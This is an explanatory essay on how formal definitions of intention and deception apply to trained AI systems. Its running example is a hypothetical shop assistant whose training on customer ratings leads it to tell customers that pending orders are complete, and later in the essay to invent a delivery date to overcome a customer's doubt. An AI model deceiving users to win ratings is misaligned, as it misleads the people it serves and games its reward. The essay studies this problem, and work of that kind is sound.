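# Policy-level and action-level intent in trained AI systems

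## What do "policy", "action" and "intention" mean when the agent is a trained model?

Most definitions of deception require an intention to cause a false belief, so someone who passes on an outdated train time in good faith misleads her listener but does not deceive him. This requirement is hard to apply to a trained artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the intention could belong to the system's policy or to a single action. The policy is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, and training shapes it over many examples. An action is one output in one context, such as a reply to a user. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intention at both levels, and the definitions do not always agree.

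A customer asks an online shop's AI assistant whether her order is complete. The database that the assistant reads correctly lists the order as pending, but the assistant replies that it is complete, and she believes it. Months earlier, during training, customers had given higher ratings to replies that left them thinking their orders were complete, and the training procedure adjusted the model until it reliably produced such replies. Nobody asked for false statements. The reply came from one copy of the model in one conversation, but the model gives such replies because of how training selected it, and a company chose the ratings as the target. People disagree about which of these, if any, intended to deceive her.

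### Policies, actions and training

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, a policy is a function that takes the current situation, or state, and returns a probability for each available action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies these terms to language models. The prompt is the state, the generated response is the action, and the policy, written π(y|x), gives the probability of response y to prompt x. A trained network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, determine this function.

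Researchers differ on how much of a model's output counts as one action. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) treats each token (a word or a fragment of one) as an action, so one reply consists of many actions. It also uses "model" and "policy" interchangeably, since the network is the policy. For questions about deception, treating the whole reply as one action is more useful, because a reader forms a belief from the finished text.

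Training changes a model's weights according to a reward, or a measure of error called a loss, until one policy is left. For language models, a common version is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the steps for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way. The developers started with a language model they had already fine-tuned. People then compared pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which response they would prefer. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model's weights so that its responses scored higher with the reward model. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that in this last step the reward model is the language model's whole environment. The reward model predicts what people will like, so the truth of a response affects its score only as far as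 people notice and care about it.

When training ends, the developer stops changing the weights, and the result is a frozen policy. Many copies can run at once, and each running copy, with its own prompt and conversation, is an instance. All instances share the same weights, and a customer's messages do not alter them unless the developer later uses those messages for further training. Two instances may still behave very differently because their conversations differ, which is known as in-context adaptation, but the mapping from contexts to replies stays the same. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a change of context easily modifies a language model's beliefs, and that models readily take the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

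Philosophers use "policy" differently, to mean a general intention that a person commits to. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a diner who likes wine but also wants to work after dinner, and who commits to "a general intention, a personal rule" of one glass. Halfway through the meal, the diner briefly prefers a second glass. Bratman argues that it can still be rational to keep to the rule, in part because the diner expects to regret breaking it.

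A policy of that kind is already an intention, because the diner adopted it and can reconsider or break it. A policy in machine learning requires none of this, and even a thermostat has one. A model cannot break its policy, because anything it outputs in a given context, however rarely, is part of the mapping. In this technical sense, saying that the assistant "has a policy of reassuring customers" describes its inputs and outputs but leaves open whether any intention lies behind them.

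### Three senses of intention

The philosopher Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces its subject under three headings: the expression of intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives everyday examples of each. A person can intend to write a book review before she has opened the book, and she can have this intention without taking any action. When she later types, she types the words intentionally. She can also type with the further intention of writing an introductory sentence, which is her purpose in typing.

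According to the encyclopedia, a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Its example, adapted from Anscombe, is a man who earns money by pumping water into the cistern of a house and carries on after he realises that the water is poisoned. On this account, he intends to pump the water and he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires the harm.

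The order assistant could fit one of these descriptions and not the others. An intention for the future would be something like a plan to mislead the customer again next week, and an instance that answers one question and shuts down has no obvious place for such a plan. Like the man at the pump, an assistant might also know the facts and still say something false, even though the customer's false belief does not help explain why it did so. Asking about the intention with which it replied means asking which outcome does explain the reply.

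Formal definitions of intention for AI systems concern the intention with which an agent acts. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) says this explicitly and sets aside intentional action, intentions for the future and intentional mental states. A practical advantage of this choice is that an observer can test for intention without a theory of the machine's inner life. If an agent makes a choice in order to bring about an outcome, then guaranteeing that outcome should remove its reason for the choice.

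Defining intention in terms of reasons for choice also raises a philosophical problem. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the phrase "the intention with which" someone acts redescribes the action in terms of the agent's reason for it, a pro-attitude (such as a desire) together with a belief, rather than naming a mental state. He later decided that this account could not accommodate intentions for the future, and most philosophers since then have explained all three forms of intention through a mental state of intending. If they are right, the definition identifies evidence of an intention at best. On Davidson's earlier view, it could identify the intention itself, provided that something in the system functions as desires and beliefs. It is far from clear whether anything in a language model does.

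### The usual definition of deception

The dictionary definition of deception is causing someone to believe what is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) finds this too broad, because a white object that looks red in a certain light would deceive, and so would an honest speaker whose listener misunderstands her. In one example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul comes to expect a talk on C. S. Lewis.

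The traditional definition is narrower: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Many philosophers use "mislead" to include unintended cases. Unlike lying, deceiving requires that the other person actually end up with the false belief. It does not require a false statement, because a true remark can imply something false.

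Critics have amended almost every other part of this definition. Thomas Carson considers it enough that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true, even if she has no view on whether it is false. Others count keeping someone in an existing error as deception, or require the deceiver to work by supplying evidence rather than by, say, operating on the victim's brain. These versions all keep the word "intentionally", but some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow that a person can deceive inadvertently. On their view, the shop's assistant might deceive its customer whether or not it intends to.

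AI researchers disagree along similar lines. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception by a language model as "a deliberate attempt" to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and it separates deceptive intention from deceptive behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) stresses that a deceiver must privately maintain an accurate representation of the facts. It advises researchers to be cautious with mentalistic words when they cannot establish this by experiment. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), by contrast, covers both intentional and unintentional deception. Its belief misalignment measure correlates with human judgments of deception more strongly than four earlier metrics do. This is useful for identifying conversations that people consider deceptive, but it does not show that intention is irrelevant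 to whether a conversation is deceptive.

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, keep the intent clause and assess it "at the design level". They treat an outcome as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This works well for a program that somebody wrote to bluff at cards, but less well for the order assistant, because its misleading rule came from training and no designer chose it.

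### The order assistant as a causal model

A causal model lets us compare policies and actions exactly. It has a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and equations that give each variable's value from the values of its causes. Ward and colleagues use a type called a structural causal influence model, which has chance variables, decisions, and utilities (numbers that measure how well things go for the agent). A decision has no equation until the policy supplies one. The policy and the chance factors together determine everything else in the model. A setting is one assignment of values to all the chance factors.

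The order assistant needs only four variables:

- The status of the order is a chance variable. The order is complete with probability 0.8 and pending with probability 0.2, which gives two settings.
- The reply is the decision. The assistant receives the status and sends either "complete" or "pending".
- The customer's belief depends on the reply. She believes whatever it states.
- The score is the utility. The rating is 1 if she believes "complete" and 0.4 if she believes "pending", and a false statement costs 0.05.

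With two possible statuses and two possible replies, there are four policies that involve no randomness.

| Policy | Reply when complete | Reply when pending | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | "complete" | "pending" | 0.88 |
| Always reassuring | "complete" | "complete" | 0.99 |
| Always "pending" | "pending" | "pending" | 0.36 |
| Reversed | "pending" | "complete" | 0.47 |

The honest policy scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88 on average. The always-reassuring policy scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.99, so a training process that maximises the average score selects it. The penalty for false statements is 0.05, and it would have to exceed 0.6 for the honest policy to score higher.

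Ward and colleagues give a similar example, a recommender system that earns a point whenever a user watches. It can show users what they prefer or show them addictive content. Both policies earn the maximum, so the objective doesn't favour the manipulative one, whereas the objective in the order example does favour the misleading policy. The order example is still simplified. Actual training often includes a penalty that keeps the model close to an earlier version, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes, and it may never reach the highest-scoring policy. Real customers would also stop believing an assistant that called every order complete.

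An intervention on such a model replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. Suppose the customer has already received a mistaken but convincing text message from the warehouse and will believe that her order is complete whatever the assistant replies. The reply no longer affects her belief, although a false reply still carries a penalty of 0.05. Records of past conversations cannot replace this intervention. If the assistant always reassures, every customer reads "complete" and believes it, so the records contain no case in which a customer's belief differs from the reply.

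The example also exposes a difficulty with the knowledge clause in the definition of deception. The assistant receives the order's status but gives the same reply whatever the status is. Starace and colleagues, following earlier work by Ward and others, attribute a belief to a system only if it would act differently were the proposition false. By that standard, the assistant's behaviour does not reveal any belief about the order. The assistant may still meet Carson's condition, that the deceiver does not believe the claim is true. Showing that it meets the traditional condition, that the deceiver believes the claim is false, would require other evidence, perhaps from inside the network.

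Even if the assistant registers that the order is pending, its "intention" can mean two things. At the policy level, the assistant intends an outcome if that outcome explains why training ended with this policy rather than another. The relevant scores are 0.99 for always reassuring and 0.88 for honesty. At the action level, it intends an outcome if that outcome explains why it gave this reply rather than another in this context. For a pending order, the relevant scores are 0.95 for "complete" and 0.4 for "pending". The two policies send the same reply to every customer whose order is complete, so the reassuring policy's whole advantage of 0.11 comes from the one order in five that is pending, where the false reply scores 0.55 higher.

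## How do formal definitions test whether an action or a policy was intended?

The reassuring policy scores higher than the honest one, but the scores alone do not show which effect of the false reply explains the choice. The reply changes the customer's belief, raises her rating and incurs a small penalty, and any of these could be intended or a side effect. Under formal definitions, the agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome, whatever the agent chose, would remove its reason for the choice.

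### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, turned this thought experiment into a formula. Roughly, an agent who performs an action intends an outcome if he would not have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome. To work out what he would have done, they assume that he maximises expected utility, and they describe him by an "epistemic state", which consists of the causal settings he considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility for every way things could turn out. A causal setting is a causal model together with values for its background factors, so the agent can be unsure about both the facts and how the world works.

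In its initial epistemic state, the order assistant is unsure whether the order is complete or pending. After it reads the database, it is certain. For now, its utility is the score.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account uses the agent's own probability estimates, even when they are wrong. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and becomes so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis thought it extremely unlikely that the pedestrian was his uncle and would have preferred not to hit him. On this account, he therefore did not intend his uncle's death when he ran him over, although he wanted it and caused it.

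The rough version fails when an agent has more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he gains equally from each death. If the bomb made no difference to Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and the reverse is also true. The rough version therefore implies that he intends neither death. The formula solves this by holding several outcomes fixed together. An agent intends to affect a set of variables O by doing a if some set O′ that includes O satisfies this inequality:

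EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′, with O′ held as under a), for a′ in REF(a)

EU is expected utility, and REF(a) is the reference set, the alternatives we compare with the chosen action. "Held as under a" means that the variables in O′ take the values that a would have given them. The left side is what the agent expects from his choice, and the right side is what he could expect from the best alternative if it had the same effects on O′. The set O′ must also be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies the inequality. If Louis gains nothing from Sibella's death, guaranteeing Rufus's death is enough to remove his reason for planting the bomb, so Sibella's death is excluded from O′ as a side effect.

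The reference set can change the result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist, Daniel, who values each school and each clinic at one unit and pays one unit in overheads for any programme. He chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics, worth 8, over one that supports two schools and five clinics, worth 6. If the five schools were guaranteed whatever he chose, the second programme would be worth 9, so in this comparison he intends to support only schools. Compared with doing nothing, he intends to support both, because guaranteeing only the schools or only the clinics would not make doing nothing as good as his choice.

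They suggest building the reference set from the default action, which is often doing nothing, and from what other people would consider the moral choice. For a question about deception, the honest reply is an obvious candidate. They also accept that people may disagree about the right model, and that this makes intentions "model dependent".

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. For example, a surgeon removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether he lived, but she did not intend him to die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value only if the agent considers that value possible and no other possible value has higher expected utility.

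Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require that the agent had at least one other action available. A deployed model that always outputs its most probable reply has only one possible reply given its weights and context, so the definition applies to it only if we count other replies as available, for example because the same network could have produced them with different weights. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the choice of available actions to whoever builds the causal model, and they set aside the debate about free will.

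The formula can apply to policies as well as single actions. According to a footnote, the framework is unaffected if agents perform sequences of actions determined by a strategy. A policy can therefore take the place of a, and other policies can take the place of a′. The inequality is the same for actions and policies, but the alternatives differ, and the utilities may belong to a different agent.

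### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward and colleagues found a problem in the step from intending to affect a variable to intending to bring about a particular value of it. Their recommender system earns reward when a user watches. Suppose a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, and this outcome has the highest possible reward. Under the earlier definition, the system intends to bring about only this outcome because its reward is highest, even though the system cannot make users fall asleep. The definition leaves out the ordinary watching that addictive content produces, which is the actual reason the system shows that content.

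Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed part of this difficulty. They observed that a person who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win the top prize rather than intends to, and that it may make sense to count every reasonably good outcome as hoped for. Counting them all would include the ordinary watching again, but it would not exclude the sleeping user, because the step does not require the agent to have any influence over the value in question.

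Ward and colleagues instead treat intention as applying to an outcome in a particular setting. In their example, a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. He intends the submarines to go east when the mines are to the east, and west when the mines are to the west. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine enters the minefield by chance, he did not intend that outcome, because it would have happened whatever he sent.

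They first state the idea informally for actions and then define it for policies. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables O in setting e if three conditions hold:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y there is a set of chosen settings. The setting e is among the chosen settings of every variable in O.
2. The reference set contains a policy π̂ that would do at least as well as π if each variable in Y were held, in its chosen settings, at the value it has under π. In symbols, E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y held as under π in the chosen settings].
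3. No smaller set of variables, and no smaller sets of settings, satisfy that inequality.

The first condition allows for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep the money if donating brought only one of these benefits. All three belong to Y. Her donation also signs her up for a newsletter, but the third condition excludes this from Y, because once the three benefits are guaranteed she has no reason to donate, even if the newsletter is not guaranteed.

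The second condition matters most. It uses what Ward and colleagues call a contextual intervention, which replaces a variable's equation in some settings and leaves it unchanged in others. An ordinary intervention would guarantee that every user watches, but a contextual one can be limited to users whom the system could have influenced. The definition can therefore handle the sleeping user, whom the system could not have influenced.

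If an agent intentionally causes an outcome in this sense, then its decision is also an actual cause of the outcome, at least in the agent's own model of the world. To see why, suppose the outcome in some setting would have been the same under the alternative policy. Holding the outcome fixed in that setting would then change nothing, so the setting could be left out, which the third condition rules out. An agent therefore cannot intentionally cause an outcome that it believes it cannot influence.

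This result conflicts with some judgments about people. In a case that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. They say that Jones intends to kill Smith even if Black is certain to succeed. But if Jones knows that Smith will die whatever he does, then under Ward and colleagues' definition he does not intentionally cause the death. The disagreement matters for deception because a customer may hear the same falsehood from several sources. If an assistant knows she will believe it anyway, then under Ward and colleagues' definition it cannot intend to make her believe it. But such an assistant gains nothing from the false reply and still incurs the penalty, so if it gives that reply, it must have another reason, which the test would pick out.

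Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal diagram contains a path from its decision, through that outcome, to its utility. In the order example, the path runs from the reply through the customer's belief to the score. If the developer replaced customer ratings with scores from auditors who compare each reply with the database, the path through the customer's belief would disappear, and the agent could no longer intend to influence her belief for the sake of the score. When a path does exist, the outcome would be intended under some choice of equations and probabilities, but not necessarily under the actual ones.

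The definition is limited to models with a single decision. Ward and colleagues note that this covers supervised learning and the choice of a whole policy, and they leave multiple decisions to future work. This limits how the definition applies to conversations. For example, an assistant might answer several questions truthfully to gain a customer's trust, then mislead her about the one that matters. If we treat its policy for the whole conversation as one decision, the definition can identify the final false belief as intended, but it cannot then be applied separately to the early, truthful answers to find the intention behind them.

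### Testing the order assistant

At the policy level, always reassuring the customer earns an average rating of 0.99, and honesty earns 0.88. If the customer's belief is held fixed at "complete" when the order is pending, she believes it is complete even though the honest assistant tells her the truth, and the rating is 1. Honesty then averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.00, which is more than 0.99. Honesty scores higher only when the belief is fixed in the pending setting, so that setting must be included. Fixing the belief in the complete setting doesn't change the ratings, because the customer already believes "complete" there under both policies. The reassuring policy therefore intentionally causes the customer's belief only in pending cases, which are exactly the cases where the belief is false.

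Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition gives a coarser result. It holds the belief fixed in every setting and implies that the assistant intends customers to believe "complete", without distinguishing true beliefs from false ones. A modeller could add a variable for whether the belief is false, but Ward and colleagues' version identifies the false cases without one.

To test the action, suppose the assistant has read that the order is pending. If the customer will believe "complete" whichever reply she gets, replying "pending" earns 1.00 instead of 0.40, because her rating is 1 and there is no penalty. This is more than the 0.95 for the false reply. The false belief was therefore the reason for the false reply, so the assistant intended that belief at the action level too.

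| Choice | Alternative | Score of choice | Score of alternative | Alternative with belief held at "complete" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reassuring | Honest | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Always reassuring | Always "pending" | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| "Complete" when pending | "Pending" | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| "Complete" when complete | "Pending" | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The second row shows that the result depends on the reference set. If the only alternative is to call every order pending, holding the belief at "complete" raises that policy's score to 0.96, still below 0.99, because the policy makes false statements about 80% of orders. The belief alone then does not explain the choice, so an investigator who left the honest policy out of the reference set would conclude from the test that the assistant did not intend the belief.

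In the last row, the assistant truthfully tells a customer that her order is complete. Her true belief does not count as intended because, even with that belief guaranteed, the alternative would still incur the penalty for a false statement. This result would change if the diagram treated the truth of the reply as a separate variable. Guaranteeing both the belief and the truth of the reply would then make the alternative as good, and the assistant would intend both. The result for the false reply to a pending order is the same in either diagram.

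The two levels agree here because both calculations use the same numbers. There is good reason to use the score at the policy level, since training maximised it. The action-level calculation treats the score as the instance's own utility, but the example gives no evidence for that. The instance may have no representation of ratings. Suppose it prefers the familiar reply, so that "complete" is worth 1 to it and "pending" 0, whatever the customer believes. Guaranteeing her belief would not make "pending" more attractive, so the instance would not intend the belief, although the policy-level result would stand. Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version of their definition, which doesn't use utilities and instead tests whether the system changes its behaviour once the outcome is guaranteed.

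Both definitions also fail when the reference set contains something better than the agent's choice. If an honest assistant is compared with the reassuring policy, the honest policy's 0.88 is below the reassuring policy's 0.99 before we hold anything fixed. The smallest set that satisfies the inequality is therefore empty, and the assistant is classified as intending nothing. This is harmless for an ideal agent, which never chooses the worse option, but training can easily stop at a policy that is not the best available. Choosing a suitable reference set for a real network therefore requires some knowledge of which policies training could have reached and how well they would have scored.

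The definition also gives an all-or-nothing result. If the penalty for a false statement were 0.59 instead of 0.05, the reassuring policy would beat honesty by only 0.002, but the definition would still count the false belief as intended. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, treats intention as a matter of degree. His framework gives agents that act under uncertainty an agency score and an "intention quotient". He uses these scores to examine a system's behavior after it has caused harm, and he generates counterfactual versions of the events to gather more evidence. A graded measure suits trained systems better in one respect, because a small change in the reward doesn't have to switch the result from clearly intended to not intended. Someone who needs a yes-or-no answer would still have to choose a threshold.

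### Foresight, means and commitment

The definitions so far start from utility theory. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) starts from criminal law and lists twelve requirements that a definition of intent for an algorithm should meet. Several of them fit the utility-based formulas well. The agent must have alternatives, its intent depends on its own beliefs, and it can intend a result without achieving it. The result also need not be likely, since an assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to hit his target.

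Foresight is harder to establish. For Ashton, an agent can intend a result of its actions only if it foresees that result. He notes that model-free reinforcement learning systems, which learn which actions earn reward without learning why, may not explicitly predict the results of their actions. The order assistant could be like this. Training would still favour the false reply because of its effect on customers' beliefs, even if nothing in the network represented those beliefs. Ward and colleagues meet the foresight requirement by treating the causal model as the agent's own beliefs about the world. This is a reasonable way to define intention, but the calculation for the order assistant then assumes foresight without showing it.

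Another requirement is that an agent that intends a result also intends whatever it must bring about first to get that result. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to expose corruption. The court found that he still intended to corrupt a public official. Similarly, if the order assistant could get a good rating only through the customer's false belief, it intended that belief, even if its only goal was the rating.

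Whether a formula correctly identifies what an agent intends can depend on which variables the modeller includes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a student who studies to get good grades and, through them, a job. Studying lowers her utility by 1, and the grades and the job each raise it by 10. Their formula counts an outcome as intended only if it belongs to a minimal set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove her reason to study. Guaranteeing good grades would be enough, because the job would follow, so the set contains only the grades. The formula therefore implies that she does not intend to get the job, although it matters to her as much as the grades do. They get the expected answer by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her.

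The order assistant example has a similar weak point, but there the missing information is empirical. The diagram assumes that customers give high ratings because they believe their orders are complete. Perhaps they are responding to a warm, confident tone instead, and the false belief is a by-product of the same reply. If so, the assistant would have the same reason to give the reply even if the belief were guaranteed, so the belief would not be intended. Two assistants could give identical replies when only one of them intended the false belief, so transcripts alone would not show whether it was intended. The developer would have to vary tone and content separately and see which changes the ratings.

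Ashton requires a definition of intent to allow for side effects that an agent intends "obliquely" because they are almost certain to follow from what it is aiming at. A man who blows up an aeroplane for the insurance money obliquely intends the passengers' deaths, even though they don't help his claim. Ward and colleagues deliberately exclude oblique intent. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, and they count only the insurance money as intended. If tone drives the ratings, the customer's false belief is also a side effect. The assistant then did not deceive her if deception requires direct intent, but it may have if oblique intent is enough and it foresaw her mistake.

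Ashton also requires commitment. An agent intends the results of its future actions only if it is committed to those actions, which separates an intention from a plan the agent is merely considering. Ward and colleagues say they capture commitment by defining intention over policies, because an agent that has chosen a policy has committed to its future decisions. Ashton similarly suggests that an algorithm deployed with a static policy is arguably committed to acting in a particular way, and that this may be easier to prove for an algorithm than for a person. He recognises the odd consequence that a system whose fixed policy would commit a crime in some future circumstances might count as attempting the crime from the moment of deployment.

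A model with fixed weights is committed to its policy in a weaker sense than Bratman's diner, who could break the rule about wine but resolves not to. The fixed weights show only that the model will keep giving false replies, and the rest of the test is needed to determine why it gives them.

### Duff's test of failure

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, offers a test that does not use utilities. On his account, an agent's intentions are her reasons for acting, and an effect is intended if the action would have been a failure without it. His main example is Mrs Hyam, who poured petrol through Mrs Booth's letterbox and set fire to the house to frighten her into leaving town. The action would have failed if the house had not caught fire or if Mrs Booth had not been frightened, but not if everyone had escaped unhurt. Duff concludes that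 Mrs Hyam did not intend death or injury, although she foresaw that they were likely.

The formulas test whether the agent would still have a reason to act if the effect were guaranteed, whereas Duff's test is whether the action would still have been worth doing if the effect had not occurred. The two approaches agree for the order assistant. If the customer reads "complete" and does not believe it, the false reply scores 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. The honest reply would have scored 0.40, so the false reply has failed by that measure.

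The formulas and Duff's test of failure can disagree about welcome side effects. Duff imagines a teacher who gives Pat's essay a failing grade because it deserves one. He knows the grade will hurt her and is glad, because she has annoyed him all term. If Pat turns out not to mind, the grade was still right and his action has not failed, so by Duff's test he did not intend to hurt her. Suppose a fair grade is worth 5 to the teacher and Pat's hurt is worth 1, so the failing grade is worth 6 and a passing grade is worth 0. Guaranteeing fairness would raise the passing grade's value to 5, still below the failing grade's, and guaranteeing her hurt as well would raise it to 6. Both formulas therefore count her hurt as intended. If giving the failing grade were also unpleasant enough to lower its value to 5, guaranteeing fairness alone would make the two grades equal, and her hurt would no longer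 count as intended.

Whether the teacher meant to hurt Pat should not depend on that last unit. A utility function lists everything an agent values, but Duff argues that a person can value a result, expect it, and still act for a different reason. Formulas built only from utilities and probabilities do not separately represent the reason the agent acted on. They therefore risk ascribing too much intent to a trained system. A reward may favour many effects of a policy, and some of them could count as intended merely because they add a little to the policy's score.

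Duff's test has its own difficulty with machines, because an action fails only by some standard. A person's standard is her own aim in acting, while the order assistant's standard during training is the score. After deployment the assistant receives no score, and a reply that the customer disbelieves may end the conversation just as a successful one would. A conversation that continues can still provide evidence. Suppose the customer writes back that she doubts the answer, and the assistant invents a delivery date to convince her. That second reply would suggest that the first had failed by a standard operating in this instance, and not only by the one the developer used in training.

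## Which system has the intention, the frozen policy or the process that trained it?

Testing for intention means working out what an agent would have done if some outcome had been guaranteed. With a trained system, the answer depends on whether we treat the training process or the frozen policy as the agent. A developer could retrain the order assistant from scratch in a setting where the customer always believes her order is complete. Or the developer could leave the weights unchanged and tell the trained assistant, mid-conversation, that the customer will believe this whatever it replies. The assistant's behaviour might change in one case and not in the other.

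### Agents as systems that adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. An observer who looked only at their actual behaviour could miss this difference, because the rock's behaviour perfectly fits the goal of stopping water.

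Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes q to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left. It would also go left if q stayed at 0.9 and the ice became so slippery that p fell to 0.25.

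Kenton and colleagues describe this with two kinds of variables. Object-level variables record what happens in one round, namely the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is p, the mechanism for getting the cheese is q, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its policy. If changing p or q changes the policy, the diagram has an arrow from that mechanism to the policy, and arrows of this kind identify the choice as an agent's decision.

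The same method separates the mouse's goal from its means. If an experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice. It had adapted to the ice only because its position helped it get the cheese.

The effect of moving the cheese also depends on when the experimenter moves it. In a game of many rounds, where the mouse learns only from earlier ones, the experimenter could move the cheese in every round. The mouse can then learn about the change and adapt, so this is a pre-policy intervention. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese in a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse goes right as usual. This is a post-policy intervention, and someone who tried only this would wrongly conclude that the cheese's location had nothing to do with the mouse's choice.

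If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. The thermostat does not adapt to the change, so it is not an agent on its own. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy in general does not, because it is frozen. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

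How many agents a training process contains can depend on how finely the modeller divides it. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an actor uses those estimates to choose actions. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with different utilities, while a coarser one contains a single agent that tries to influence the reward. Training a language model similarly involves several parts, including human raters, a reward model and an optimisation algorithm. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ascribe agency to a group when its joint actions are rational and goal-directed, and warn that such a group can have goals that none of its members has. On this approach, a training process could intend customers to hold false beliefs even if no rater did.

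### Policy oracles and behavioural intention

Ward and colleagues use this idea of an agent to test for intention without knowing the agent's beliefs or utilities. They represent an adaptive agent as a policy oracle, written Γ, which takes any version of a causal model and returns a policy for it. Γ(M) is the policy it returns for the original model M, where nobody has intervened. An oracle is robustly optimal if the policy it returns for each version has the highest possible expected utility in that version.

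To test for behavioural intention, an investigator first records the policy π = Γ(M). The investigator then holds some outcomes at the values they take under π, in chosen settings, and obtains a new policy from the oracle. The oracle behaviourally intends those outcomes if the policy changes:

Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y held as under π in the chosen settings)

As in the earlier definition, Y and the chosen settings must be minimal, but an observed change in behaviour replaces the comparison of expected utilities.

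On its own, this condition is easy to meet, because any change of policy satisfies it, even a change for the worse. An oracle that returned a random policy each time would appear to intend almost everything. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate the better a system fits the model of a rational agent that maximises utility. Their Theorem 14 states when behavioural intention coincides with subjective intention, the kind defined by the agent's own beliefs and utilities. There are two conditions:

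1. The oracle is robustly optimal.
2. The oracle returns π instead of an alternative π̂ only if π has strictly higher expected utility.

The proof relies on the fact that fixing outcomes at the values they take under π does not change π's own expected utility. If π̂ is still worse than π when those outcomes are guaranteed, there is no subjective intention, and an optimal oracle would not switch to π̂. So if the oracle does switch, the intention was present. Conversely, if guaranteeing the outcomes makes π̂ strictly better, an optimal oracle must switch.

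The second condition breaks ties. When guaranteeing the outcomes makes π̂ exactly as good as π, an optimal oracle could return either policy. The second condition makes the oracle return π̂ by treating it as a baseline that the agent leaves only for a better policy.

Ties can easily arise in questions about deception. If the order assistant received no penalty for false statements, guaranteeing the customer's belief would give honesty and reassurance the same average score of 1.00. The reward would then not favor changing the model, whether training started from an honest one or a reassuring one. The test would detect an intention if training started from the honest model but miss it if training started from the reassuring one, although the reward was identical. For a real training process, the second condition is therefore partly an assumption about where training starts.

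### Retraining the order assistant

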